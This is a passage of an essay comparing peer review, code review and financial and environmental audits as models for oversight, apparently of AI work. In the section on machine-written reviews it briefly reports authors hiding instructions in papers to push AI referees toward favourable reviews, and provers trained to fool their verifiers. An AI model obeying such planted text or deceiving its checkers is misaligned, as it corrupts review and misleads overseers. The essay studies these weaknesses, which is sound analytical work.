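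Because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, much of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 94% agreement that Leike cited for talks and spotlights also came almost entirely from papers that neither committee picked. In 2021 the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for these honors, and only three papers were on both lists. Of the 29 papers that one committee honored, the other rejected 13.

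Disagreement puts a lower limit on error. If every paper has a right decision, exactly one committee is wrong each time they disagree, so with 23% disagreement the average committee gets at least 11.5% of papers wrong. Disagreement doesn't set a corresponding upper limit, because both committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they include, and so agree perfectly without assessing quality.

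But many papers may not have a right decision. Referees at NeurIPS judge novelty as well as rigor, so two of them can find the same faults in a paper and still disagree about whether it is interesting. After adjusting for harsh and lenient referees, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in scores came from opinions other referees did not share. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate in 2021 fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. The overall disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how many faults referees miss.

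A few details from 2021 come closer to measuring that. The organizers eventually rejected four papers for a fatal flaw even though one committee had accepted them, one as a spotlight. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how the 2014 papers had fared. Among accepted papers, referees' scores had no significant correlation with the number of citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. They concluded that the referees were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who mainly wants to keep bad work out, although citations measure influence rather than truth.

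### What keeps authors honest

None of these experiments tested referees against authors trying to deceive them. A careful reader could find the errors the *BMJ* planted in the text, whereas an author who invents data can describe a flawless study. Smith, writing as an editor in 1997, listed the inability to detect fraud among peer review's known defects.

Peer review can still work if few authors cheat. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes science as a system that assumes good faith and penalizes dishonesty. Funders can cut off a dishonest researcher, universities can fire her, journals can retract her papers, and colleagues can refuse to work with her. In a 2002 survey of American scientists, 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career respondents admitted falsifying data in the previous three years, though people underreport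 such things. A study of more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014 found improperly duplicated images in 3.8% of them, and at least half of these cases looked deliberate.

Refereeing also depends on good faith, because journals almost never pay referees. Drozdz and Ladomery explain that many referees feel a duty to other scientists and expect them to return the favor. This is a form of repeated dealings that works as long as people who submit papers also review them. Even among honest scientists, 10% of referees write half of the reviews.

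### Paper mills

Paper mills are companies that mass-produce poor or invented research papers and sell places on the list of authors to researchers who need publications to advance their careers. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025) puts the number of paper mills at more than 1,000. According to *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* (2026), mills take data from public databases, run standard analyses on it and use AI to write the introduction and discussion.

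Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper mill products had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. Some of the apparent growth may be due to people searching harder for fakes, but experts think most paper mill products have never been detected.

If a paper mill can choose its referees or has an editor working for it, the number of errors an honest referee would find makes no difference. Some journals let authors suggest referees, and *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors* (2026) warns that these may be members of the mill using fictitious email addresses. At *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns in the papers they accepted or submitted. These editors made up 0.25% of the total and handled 1.3%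 of the journal's papers, but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The journal had also retracted papers that 25 of them had written. These statistics can't prove that a particular editor was corrupt, but one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to one another.

Penalties have not kept up either. Richardson and colleagues traced 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers, which implies that the studies did not take place as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. In the deterrence model, the chance of being penalized is therefore small even after someone has publicly pointed out the evidence. Even retraction doesn't always stop people from relying on a paper. Houghton notes that a notorious 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine had been cited 643 times before its retraction in 2010 and 820 times since, though some of these later citations will have been criticisms.

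Databases that index scientific journals can punish a whole journal by dropping it, which makes its papers worthless to many people who pay to be published. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, a company that advertises journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After the database Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA took them off its website and replaced them with others. Many papers in ARDA's journals were far outside the journal's subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. An attentive editor could have caught that without any expertise.

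Sellers in Klein and Leffler's market stayed honest partly because a firm caught cheating could not come back under another name. But paper mills can move to another journal and use new authors, and they have no scientific reputation to lose. Their success supports the view that peer review relied heavily on good faith and the fear of disgrace. One of Richardson's coauthors compared fighting paper mills to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon", in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025).

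### Machine-written papers and reviews

Journals could ask for the raw data, but AI is making that a weaker defense against fabrication. A journal's editor-in-chief warns in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* (2026) that AI systems trained on open data can generate realistic datasets for experiments that never happened. The invented data can meet the usual statistical standards, so a referee would also have to confirm where it came from.

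AI also makes papers quicker to write, so there are more of them to review. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, received about 7,000 submissions in 2024, 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026). Many referees seem to have responded by having AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower.

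Each ICLR paper had about four reviews. If the flagged reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers received at least one and about 20% received two or more. Two reviews from the same AI model are like the opinions of Goldman's expert and his disciple, since the second adds little to the first. So the organizers may have had fewer independent opinions on some papers than they thought. A referee who passes off an AI review as her own also gets her papers reviewed without doing her share of the reviewing.

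Some conferences now openly use AI to review papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI reviews science* that AAAI, a general AI conference, gave each 2026 submission one AI review alongside two human ones. AI reviews would help most if they found errors that people miss. AI sometimes does find such errors, as with Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis. But successes like this don't show what share of errors AI referees catch, or how often they report errors that aren't there.

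Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and records on AI in research and reviewing. They found good evidence that AI can produce reviews on a large scale, but they caution that a helpful or human-like review is not necessarily reliable. Researchers could test reliability more directly with Godlee's method, by sending the same papers, with planted errors, to people and to AI systems and counting the errors that both miss. An AI referee that found only 29% of the errors would still be valuable if most of those were errors that people overlook. Lee suspects that AI may share the human preference for positive results, because it learns from a literature in which more than 80% of papers report them. Nobody has tested this yet, but Lee proposes experiments to do so.

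Even if AI referees did well in such a trial, they might do worse once authors adapted to them. Some authors have already hidden instructions in their papers telling AI referees to give favorable reviews. Wang, Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which authors could use repeated feedback from an AI referee to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. A human referee sees a paper once or twice, but an author with access to the same AI model can privately test hundreds of versions and submit the highest-scoring one. The sneaky provers at OpenAI learned to fool their verifiers in a similar way. A fair trial of AI referees would therefore have to let dishonest authors practice against them first.

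## Code review: what does being able to run the work add?

A referee can't rerun a drug trial, but a programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it. In most large software projects, another programmer reads each proposed change (this is called code review), and a computer runs the changed program through a set of tests.

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe how this works at Google, where programmers were making about 20,000 changes a day:

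1. A programmer changes some code. Half of all changes affect 24 lines or fewer.
2. Software looks for common mistakes and runs the relevant tests. If a test fails, the change can go in only if the programmer explicitly overrides the result.
3. A reviewer compares the new code with the old and comments on particular lines. Most changes have only one reviewer.
4. The author revises the code or answers the comments.
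5. The reviewer approves the change, and the author adds it to the shared code.

The system that stores the shared code keeps every earlier version and records which account made each change. If a change causes trouble, developers can restore the version before it. This makes a reviewer's mistake easier to correct than a referee's, although it can't recover data stolen in the meantime.

### What reviewers comment on

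In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird reported that 44% of 873 programmers at Microsoft said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But of 570 comments from real reviews, only 78 (14%) were about defects, mostly simple slips in logic, and five were about security. Another 165 (29%) suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. In the second-largest group of comments, people asked or explained what a change was for.

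At Google, Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 programmers about a change they had recently had reviewed. All 44 considered code review valuable, but only two said a reviewer had found a bug. Even at that rate, reviewers would find bugs in about 900 changes a day across the company, though 44 people are too few for a reliable estimate. Google had introduced code review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand.

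These figures don't show how many defects reviewers miss. A reviewer has nothing to report if the code is sound, and tests remove some defects before anyone reads it. But the interviews at Microsoft suggest that reviewers also comment on what is easy to see. One senior developer had seen reviewers complain about formatting and miss security problems. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing it, and that reviewers who already knew the code gave deeper comments. Reviewers who didn't know it often went to the author's desk to ask.

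### Reviews of code with planted flaws

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to plant flaws, as Godlee's team did at the *BMJ*. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The code didn't check what users typed. In one version, this let an attacker tamper with a database query, a well-known weakness that textbooks cover. In the other, it let a user gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

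Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. Only 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second version (21%) found its flaw, although both flaws have the same cause and nearly the same fix. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a security problem, without saying what it was. After this warning, 20 of them found it and 60 still did not.

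*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell reviewers to look for security problems from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, and were told to assume that the code ran and passed all its tests. It contained two flaws: after certain errors it wrote a user's unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method.

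| What reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated protection |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| A request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The request and a 7-item checklist written for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The request made a large difference, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. Many reviewers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them. One who had missed the outdated protection explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." No one will do that assessment if every checker in the chain assumes someone else will.

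Even among reviewers who were looking for security problems, about half missed the password in the log. They were volunteers reading unfamiliar code they would never have to maintain, so a project's own programmers might do better, but a programmer with a long queue of changes to approve might do worse.

### What running the code catches

Ordinary tests would probably have missed both password flaws. Users could register and log in as usual, and the stray password would appear only after a database error that a tester might never cause. A reviewer who knows what to look for can catch such flaws by reading the code. Running the code is better for catching mistakes in code that looks right, and for showing that a change has broken a part of the program the reviewer never opened.

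Running a program also takes less expertise than reading it. The owner of an online shop who can't read PHP can install an update on a spare server and see whether customers can still pay. This gives her some evidence about the update beyond its programmers' word, but it doesn't show her what the program does in the background.

Tests also preserve what reviewers discover. Once a reviewer notices the problem with negative numbers, she can write a test that enters −5 and checks that the program rejects it. The computer can then rerun that test after every later change, even if she has left the project.

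But nobody can test every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to finish. A formal proof can cover all of them, but only for the properties that someone thought to state.

### A program proved correct

The file-compression program lean-zip has such a proof. Ten AI agents wrote the program and proved it correct in Lean, whose kernel checks programs' proofs as it checks mathematical ones. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

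decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged, so it matters that other proofs cover the steps of the compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to find bugs in lean-zip, a compression program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent testing the program, wouldn't give up on code it believed to be flawless. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. Such faults have been a problem in ordinary compression software for decades.

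Claude did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A tiny archive falsely labelled as containing an enormous file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem above doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed itself. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The proofs didn't cover this bug because they assumed that the runtime worked.

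Running the program tested assumptions the proofs relied on, while the proofs covered far more inputs than anyone could run. An overseer who hears that a program is "proved correct" still has to ask which parts the proof covers and what it establishes about them. Checking this is harder than checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can write a short and complete list of what a program should never do.

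### Trusting the tools or the people

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that even a perfect reader of source code can miss tampering by the tools that process it. Programmers read source code, but the computer runs a translation of it produced by another program, the compiler. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly added a master password to the program that logs users in. Whenever this compiler translated a new version of itself, it passed on the same tampering, so the source code of both programs could look entirely clean.

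Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people who use untrusted code. He suggested that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Programmers can reduce the risk by relying on several independent tools, as Breitner did when he translated one of Lean's checkers into a second programming language. But people write those tools too, so users still have to trust some programmers, usually because they have a record of good work.

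### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker exploited this kind of trust to target xz, a free compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project unpaid and largely alone. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. The next year, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Many of these accounts appear nowhere else online and were probably fake. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gradually gave Tan a larger role.

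By the end of 2022, Tan was a co-maintainer who could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024). In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently good work, Tan added a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker take over affected computers.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor while trying to make his computer run faster, not through code review. He noticed a program using more processing power than it should, traced the problem to xz, and warned the public on March 29, five weeks after the compromised version came out. Debian, a popular version of Linux, had returned to an older xz the day before. Freund could investigate because the code was open to anyone, but he had not been looking for an attack and might have missed a backdoor that used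 less processing power.

An automatic tool had given an earlier warning at the beginning of March, when it reported errors caused by the backdoor, and Tan answered with a misleading fix. A year before that, Tan had arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that tests open-source software. Running the code can produce a warning, but the warning does little good if it goes to the person responsible for the problem.

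Reputation didn't deter Tan either. In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers stay honest when their future business is worth more than a single fraud. Tan had earned a good name through about two years of useful work, but secret access to a vast number of computers would have been worth far more. Penalties were no threat, because the project's records identified only an account. GitHub, the website that hosted the code, disabled the account, but days later nobody could say whether a government, a criminal group or a single programmer had been behind it. The records did let other people review everything Tan had contributed.

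Tan's useful patches were weak evidence of good intentions, because a patient attacker would have sent the same ones. Rauba and colleagues warn of the same danger with AI systems. Projects can require a second person to approve every change, however trusted its author. That would have made Tan's task harder, but many reviewers in the experiments missed flaws that were less carefully hidden than Tan's.

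### Reviewing what AI writes

Google kept its reviews quick partly by keeping changes small, and reviewers at Microsoft relied on authors to explain their changes. AI makes both less dependable, because a programmer can now submit far more code and may not be able to explain code that an AI system wrote.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in more than 2,000 open-source code collections from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. If these figures applied to the same code, reviewers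 would be writing slightly more comments than before, spread over almost three times as much code.

Some accounts use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later, although it fell less among projects that had been active throughout.

Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer faults, that AI uses more lines to do the same job, or that automatic reviewers catch the obvious problems first. Remarks from people inside the AI companies point more directly to a loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why." A researcher at OpenAI saw no alternative to having a second copy of a model read what the first had written.

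### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test whether anyone at an AI company still understands its work. Auditors would sample whole contributions, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models, each of which might include hundreds of code changes. They would pick some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs that nobody had read them. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure.

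The people responsible would get only short notice, so that they couldn't cram, and would then answer questions for perhaps ninety minutes. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. Between them, they would have to show:

- a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their decisions;
- a good grasp of the main results and how they had analyzed them.

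The team would not have to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field already understands. Each important aspect would need only one person who understood it when the team approved the work.

A team with a gap in a minor area would pass on the condition that it closed the gap by a deadline. A team that failed would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company could not release any system that depended on it, even internally, until auditors confirmed that the problem was solved. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individual employees would not face discipline, so they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

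Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company. They may make people more careful, since Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked automated work more thoroughly when they felt accountable for it. But people can understand a piece of code and still miss what is wrong with it, and Jia Tan could presumably have explained the xz backdoor better than anyone. The audits are therefore a better defense against a gradual loss of understanding than against sabotage. For sabotage, Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues, similar to the experiments with planted flaws, in which a company would direct an AI system to subvert the company's research and see whether the usual checks caught the sabotage.

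Bodkin and colleagues also worry that auditors may not want to find gaps in understanding. Managers who want to release a product on time could put pressure on internal auditors, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or for access to its models. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a strong remedy would be to make outside audits compulsory and not let the company choose the auditor.

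## Financial audit: does it matter who appoints and pays the checker?

The worry that auditors will go easy on companies that pay them comes from financial accounting, where listed companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. In many countries shareholders vote on the choice, but they usually approve whoever the directors propose. Auditors are supposed to protect people who can't check the accounts themselves, but their income depends on the companies that prepare those accounts.

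### What an audit can find

A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so auditors examine only some of them. They compare entries with the invoices and contracts behind them, count part of the stock, and write to banks and customers to confirm how much the company has in the bank and how much it is owed. Writing directly matters because a manager who invents a sale can also forge the invoice for it. To fake a bank's reply, he needs an accomplice or has to trick the auditor into writing to the wrong address.

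At the end of an audit, the auditors give an opinion. A clean opinion means they have reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions. It doesn't guarantee that every entry is true.

A random sample is more likely to include a false entry when false entries are common. If a share f of the entries is false, n random checks include at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for independent referees.

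If 1% of entries are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%, and the auditors would need roughly 30,000 checks to raise it to 95%. The size of the company hardly matters, because a sample of 300 works about as well on 100 million entries as on 100,000.

The formula assumes that auditors recognize a false entry when they see one. If good forgeries fool them half the time, their chance of catching at least one false entry when 1% of entries are false drops from 95% to 78%.

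A few large false entries can still add up to a large fraud, so auditors often sample by value, which makes a $1 million entry a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 entry. A single false entry that makes up 1% of the total value has a 95% chance of being picked in 300 draws. Predictable rules are easier to get around. Staff at HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose fraud came to light in 2003, kept many false entries below $5,000 because they knew the auditors looked only at larger ones.

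### Enron and Wirecard

In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The sum was too large for an auditor to miss through sampling. The money was supposedly in accounts that trustees managed at Asian banks, and the accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard collapsed within days of two banks in the Philippines saying that papers in their names were fake. EY called it an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, but asking the Singapore bank directly was a standard check that needed no special insight.

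EY had a valuable name to protect, and so did Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron hid debts in partnerships it controlled and went bankrupt in December 2001. It had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so the firm was risking far more than Enron could pay it. Klein and Leffler's theory suggests that this risk should have kept Andersen honest. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron because of its risky accounting, but they also noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it as a client. When a member of Andersen's own standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

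Part of the explanation is that all of a firm's partners share the damage to its reputation, while the loss of a client may fall mainly on one partner. The partner in charge of the Enron audit would have lost most of his practice if Enron had left. Andersen had also learned that getting caught could cost it little. In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, fined it $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Most of Andersen's other clients stayed.

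A more basic problem with applying Klein and Leffler's theory to auditing is that it assumes the buyers who suffer from shoddy goods can abandon the seller. A bad audit mainly hurts shareholders and lenders, but the company's managers have a large say in who does the next one. Managers with something to hide may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

Exposure eventually destroyed Andersen. After its staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Clients were fleeing a criminal case as well as a scandal, so it is hard to say how much damage the loss of reputation would have done alone. EY survived the Wirecard scandal, though it lost some German clients, and in 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined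 it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms, so big companies have few alternatives and governments have a reason not to destroy another.

These two disasters show that even a firm with a great deal to lose may skip a simple check. We can't tell from them how often reputation fails to keep auditors honest, since honest audits don't make the news.

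### How much fraud stays hidden

External auditors rarely discover the frauds that fraud examiners investigate. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analyzes 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal auditors 15% and managers' reviews 13%. External audits exposed about 2%, although 83% of the victims had them. More than half of the tips came from employees. Wirecard fits this pattern, since a lawyer in its Singapore office gave documents to the *Financial Times*, which began publishing stories based on them in 2019.

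The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that matters most to shareholders. Most involved theft or corruption, and the median loss overall was $104,000, too little to matter in a large company's accounts. The sample also omits frauds that people didn't attempt because they expected an audit. In an earlier study of frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that auditors had uncovered about one in ten.

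All such figures cover only discovered frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many remain hidden. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had no reason to protect the old firm's mistakes, and investors and journalists also scrutinized these companies more closely. This made frauds that would normally have stayed hidden more likely to come out.

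Suppose investigators find fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, which received extra scrutiny, and at 3% of other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, at least 9% of the other companies were cheating, and at most a third of those were caught. The share caught could be lower than a third, because investigators may have missed some fraud at Andersen's former clients despite the extra scrutiny.

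With the real data, Dyck, Morse and Zingales also got about one-third. They estimated that 10% of large listed American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The estimate depends on whether Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. The researchers found no sign of a difference before the collapse, but if Andersen had attracted the worst companies, their estimate of hidden fraud elsewhere would be too high.

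### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

None of this shows that auditors would do better if someone else appointed and paid them. To find out, researchers would have to change the arrangement for some auditors and not for others. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

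Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them.

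The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
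3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

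Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low reading. Under the new system, such false readings were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of 80%.

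Plants in the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and was now more likely to hear about them.

The experiment shows that the package worked as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of the first three changes (taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, better pay for auditors, and repeated measurements), because every plant in the new system got them together. Pay for accuracy was added a year later. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped further, but they did not randomize it separately. They could rule out that the new system had simply attracted more honest audit firms, because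 some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants that had not chosen them.

The changes may also have depended on one another. Without repeated measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still taken a bribe. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have weighed the risk of being caught by repeated measurements against the rewards of being known as lenient. And an auditor who could not afford to take samples would have had little to report, even under random assignment. A government that copied only one of the changes might therefore get much less than the 80% reduction.

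Gujarat's regulator also had an advantage over shareholders, because the colleges could remeasure the same chimney or drain. Pollution varies from day to day, but comparing many pairs of readings shows whether an auditor's readings are systematically too low. In a financial audit, nobody can repeat last year's negotiations to find out whether a company's customers intended to pay.

### Inspecting the auditors

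After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. US companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an inspector that auditors can't choose. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

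The main measure in a PCAOB inspection is the share of examined audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that this share fell at the four largest firms from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In 2025 it was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG, but 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO, the next two largest firms. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the share at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

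These numbers are rates of deficient audits, not of fraud. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. If an auditor never wrote to the bank to confirm the company's balance, the audit is deficient even if the money is there. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the results may not represent a firm's other work or be comparable from year to year. Gujarat's rechecks avoided this problem because they were random.

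George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the largest firms improved as much as the latest figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025 instead of 8%. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the improvement a year earlier, but this time it offered no explanation. Firms can privately challenge draft findings, which the board can then remove. Kramer sees a possible sign of such challenges in the dates of the four reports, which were all the same in 2025 but spread over nine weeks in 2026. EY's rate fell the furthest, from 28% to 5%. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and the public doesn't know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

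Kramer admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The firms may have improved, and the high rates at Grant Thornton and BDO show that inspectors were still finding faults. But outsiders can't tell better audits from gentler inspections, because they see only the final reports. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors which findings disappeared between the draft and final reports.

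The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the SEC also approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, which the SEC's chair described as a check on the board's power over audit firms. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

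The PCAOB's power to punish auditors is in dispute. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people whom the SEC wants to fine for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial. The SEC can take such cases to a federal court instead of its own judges. The PCAOB can't, as Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog’s Future at Risk After Supreme Court’s SEC Ruling* (2024) explains, so if the same rule applies to it, it may be unable to impose fines unless Congress changes the law. An accountant is already challenging its disciplinary process, its funding and how its officers get their jobs. In June 2026 an appeals court decided only that he can't sue anonymously, according to King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge to PCAOB Disciplinary* (2026). For now the PCAOB continues to inspect and discipline auditors.

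### Expert reviewers or a regulator with a fixed plan?

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. A fellow auditor may be better than a government inspector at sensing which audits went wrong, but an inspector can announce in advance how much they will check. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice between peer review and government inspection.

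In the model, a company wants investors' money for a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The auditor always approves a good project and catches a bad one with probability b, which rises with effort. After a clean opinion, someone acting for the investors can check the auditor's work. If the opinion was wrong, the check exposes this with probability a, and the auditor pays a penalty. More effort and more checking both cost more. The auditor's best choice is

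b = (l/2) × a,

where l is the size of the penalty relative to the cost of effort. Auditors therefore work harder when they expect more checking.

A fellow auditor decides how much to check after seeing the opinion. The best choice at that point is

a = i × (probability that the project is bad),

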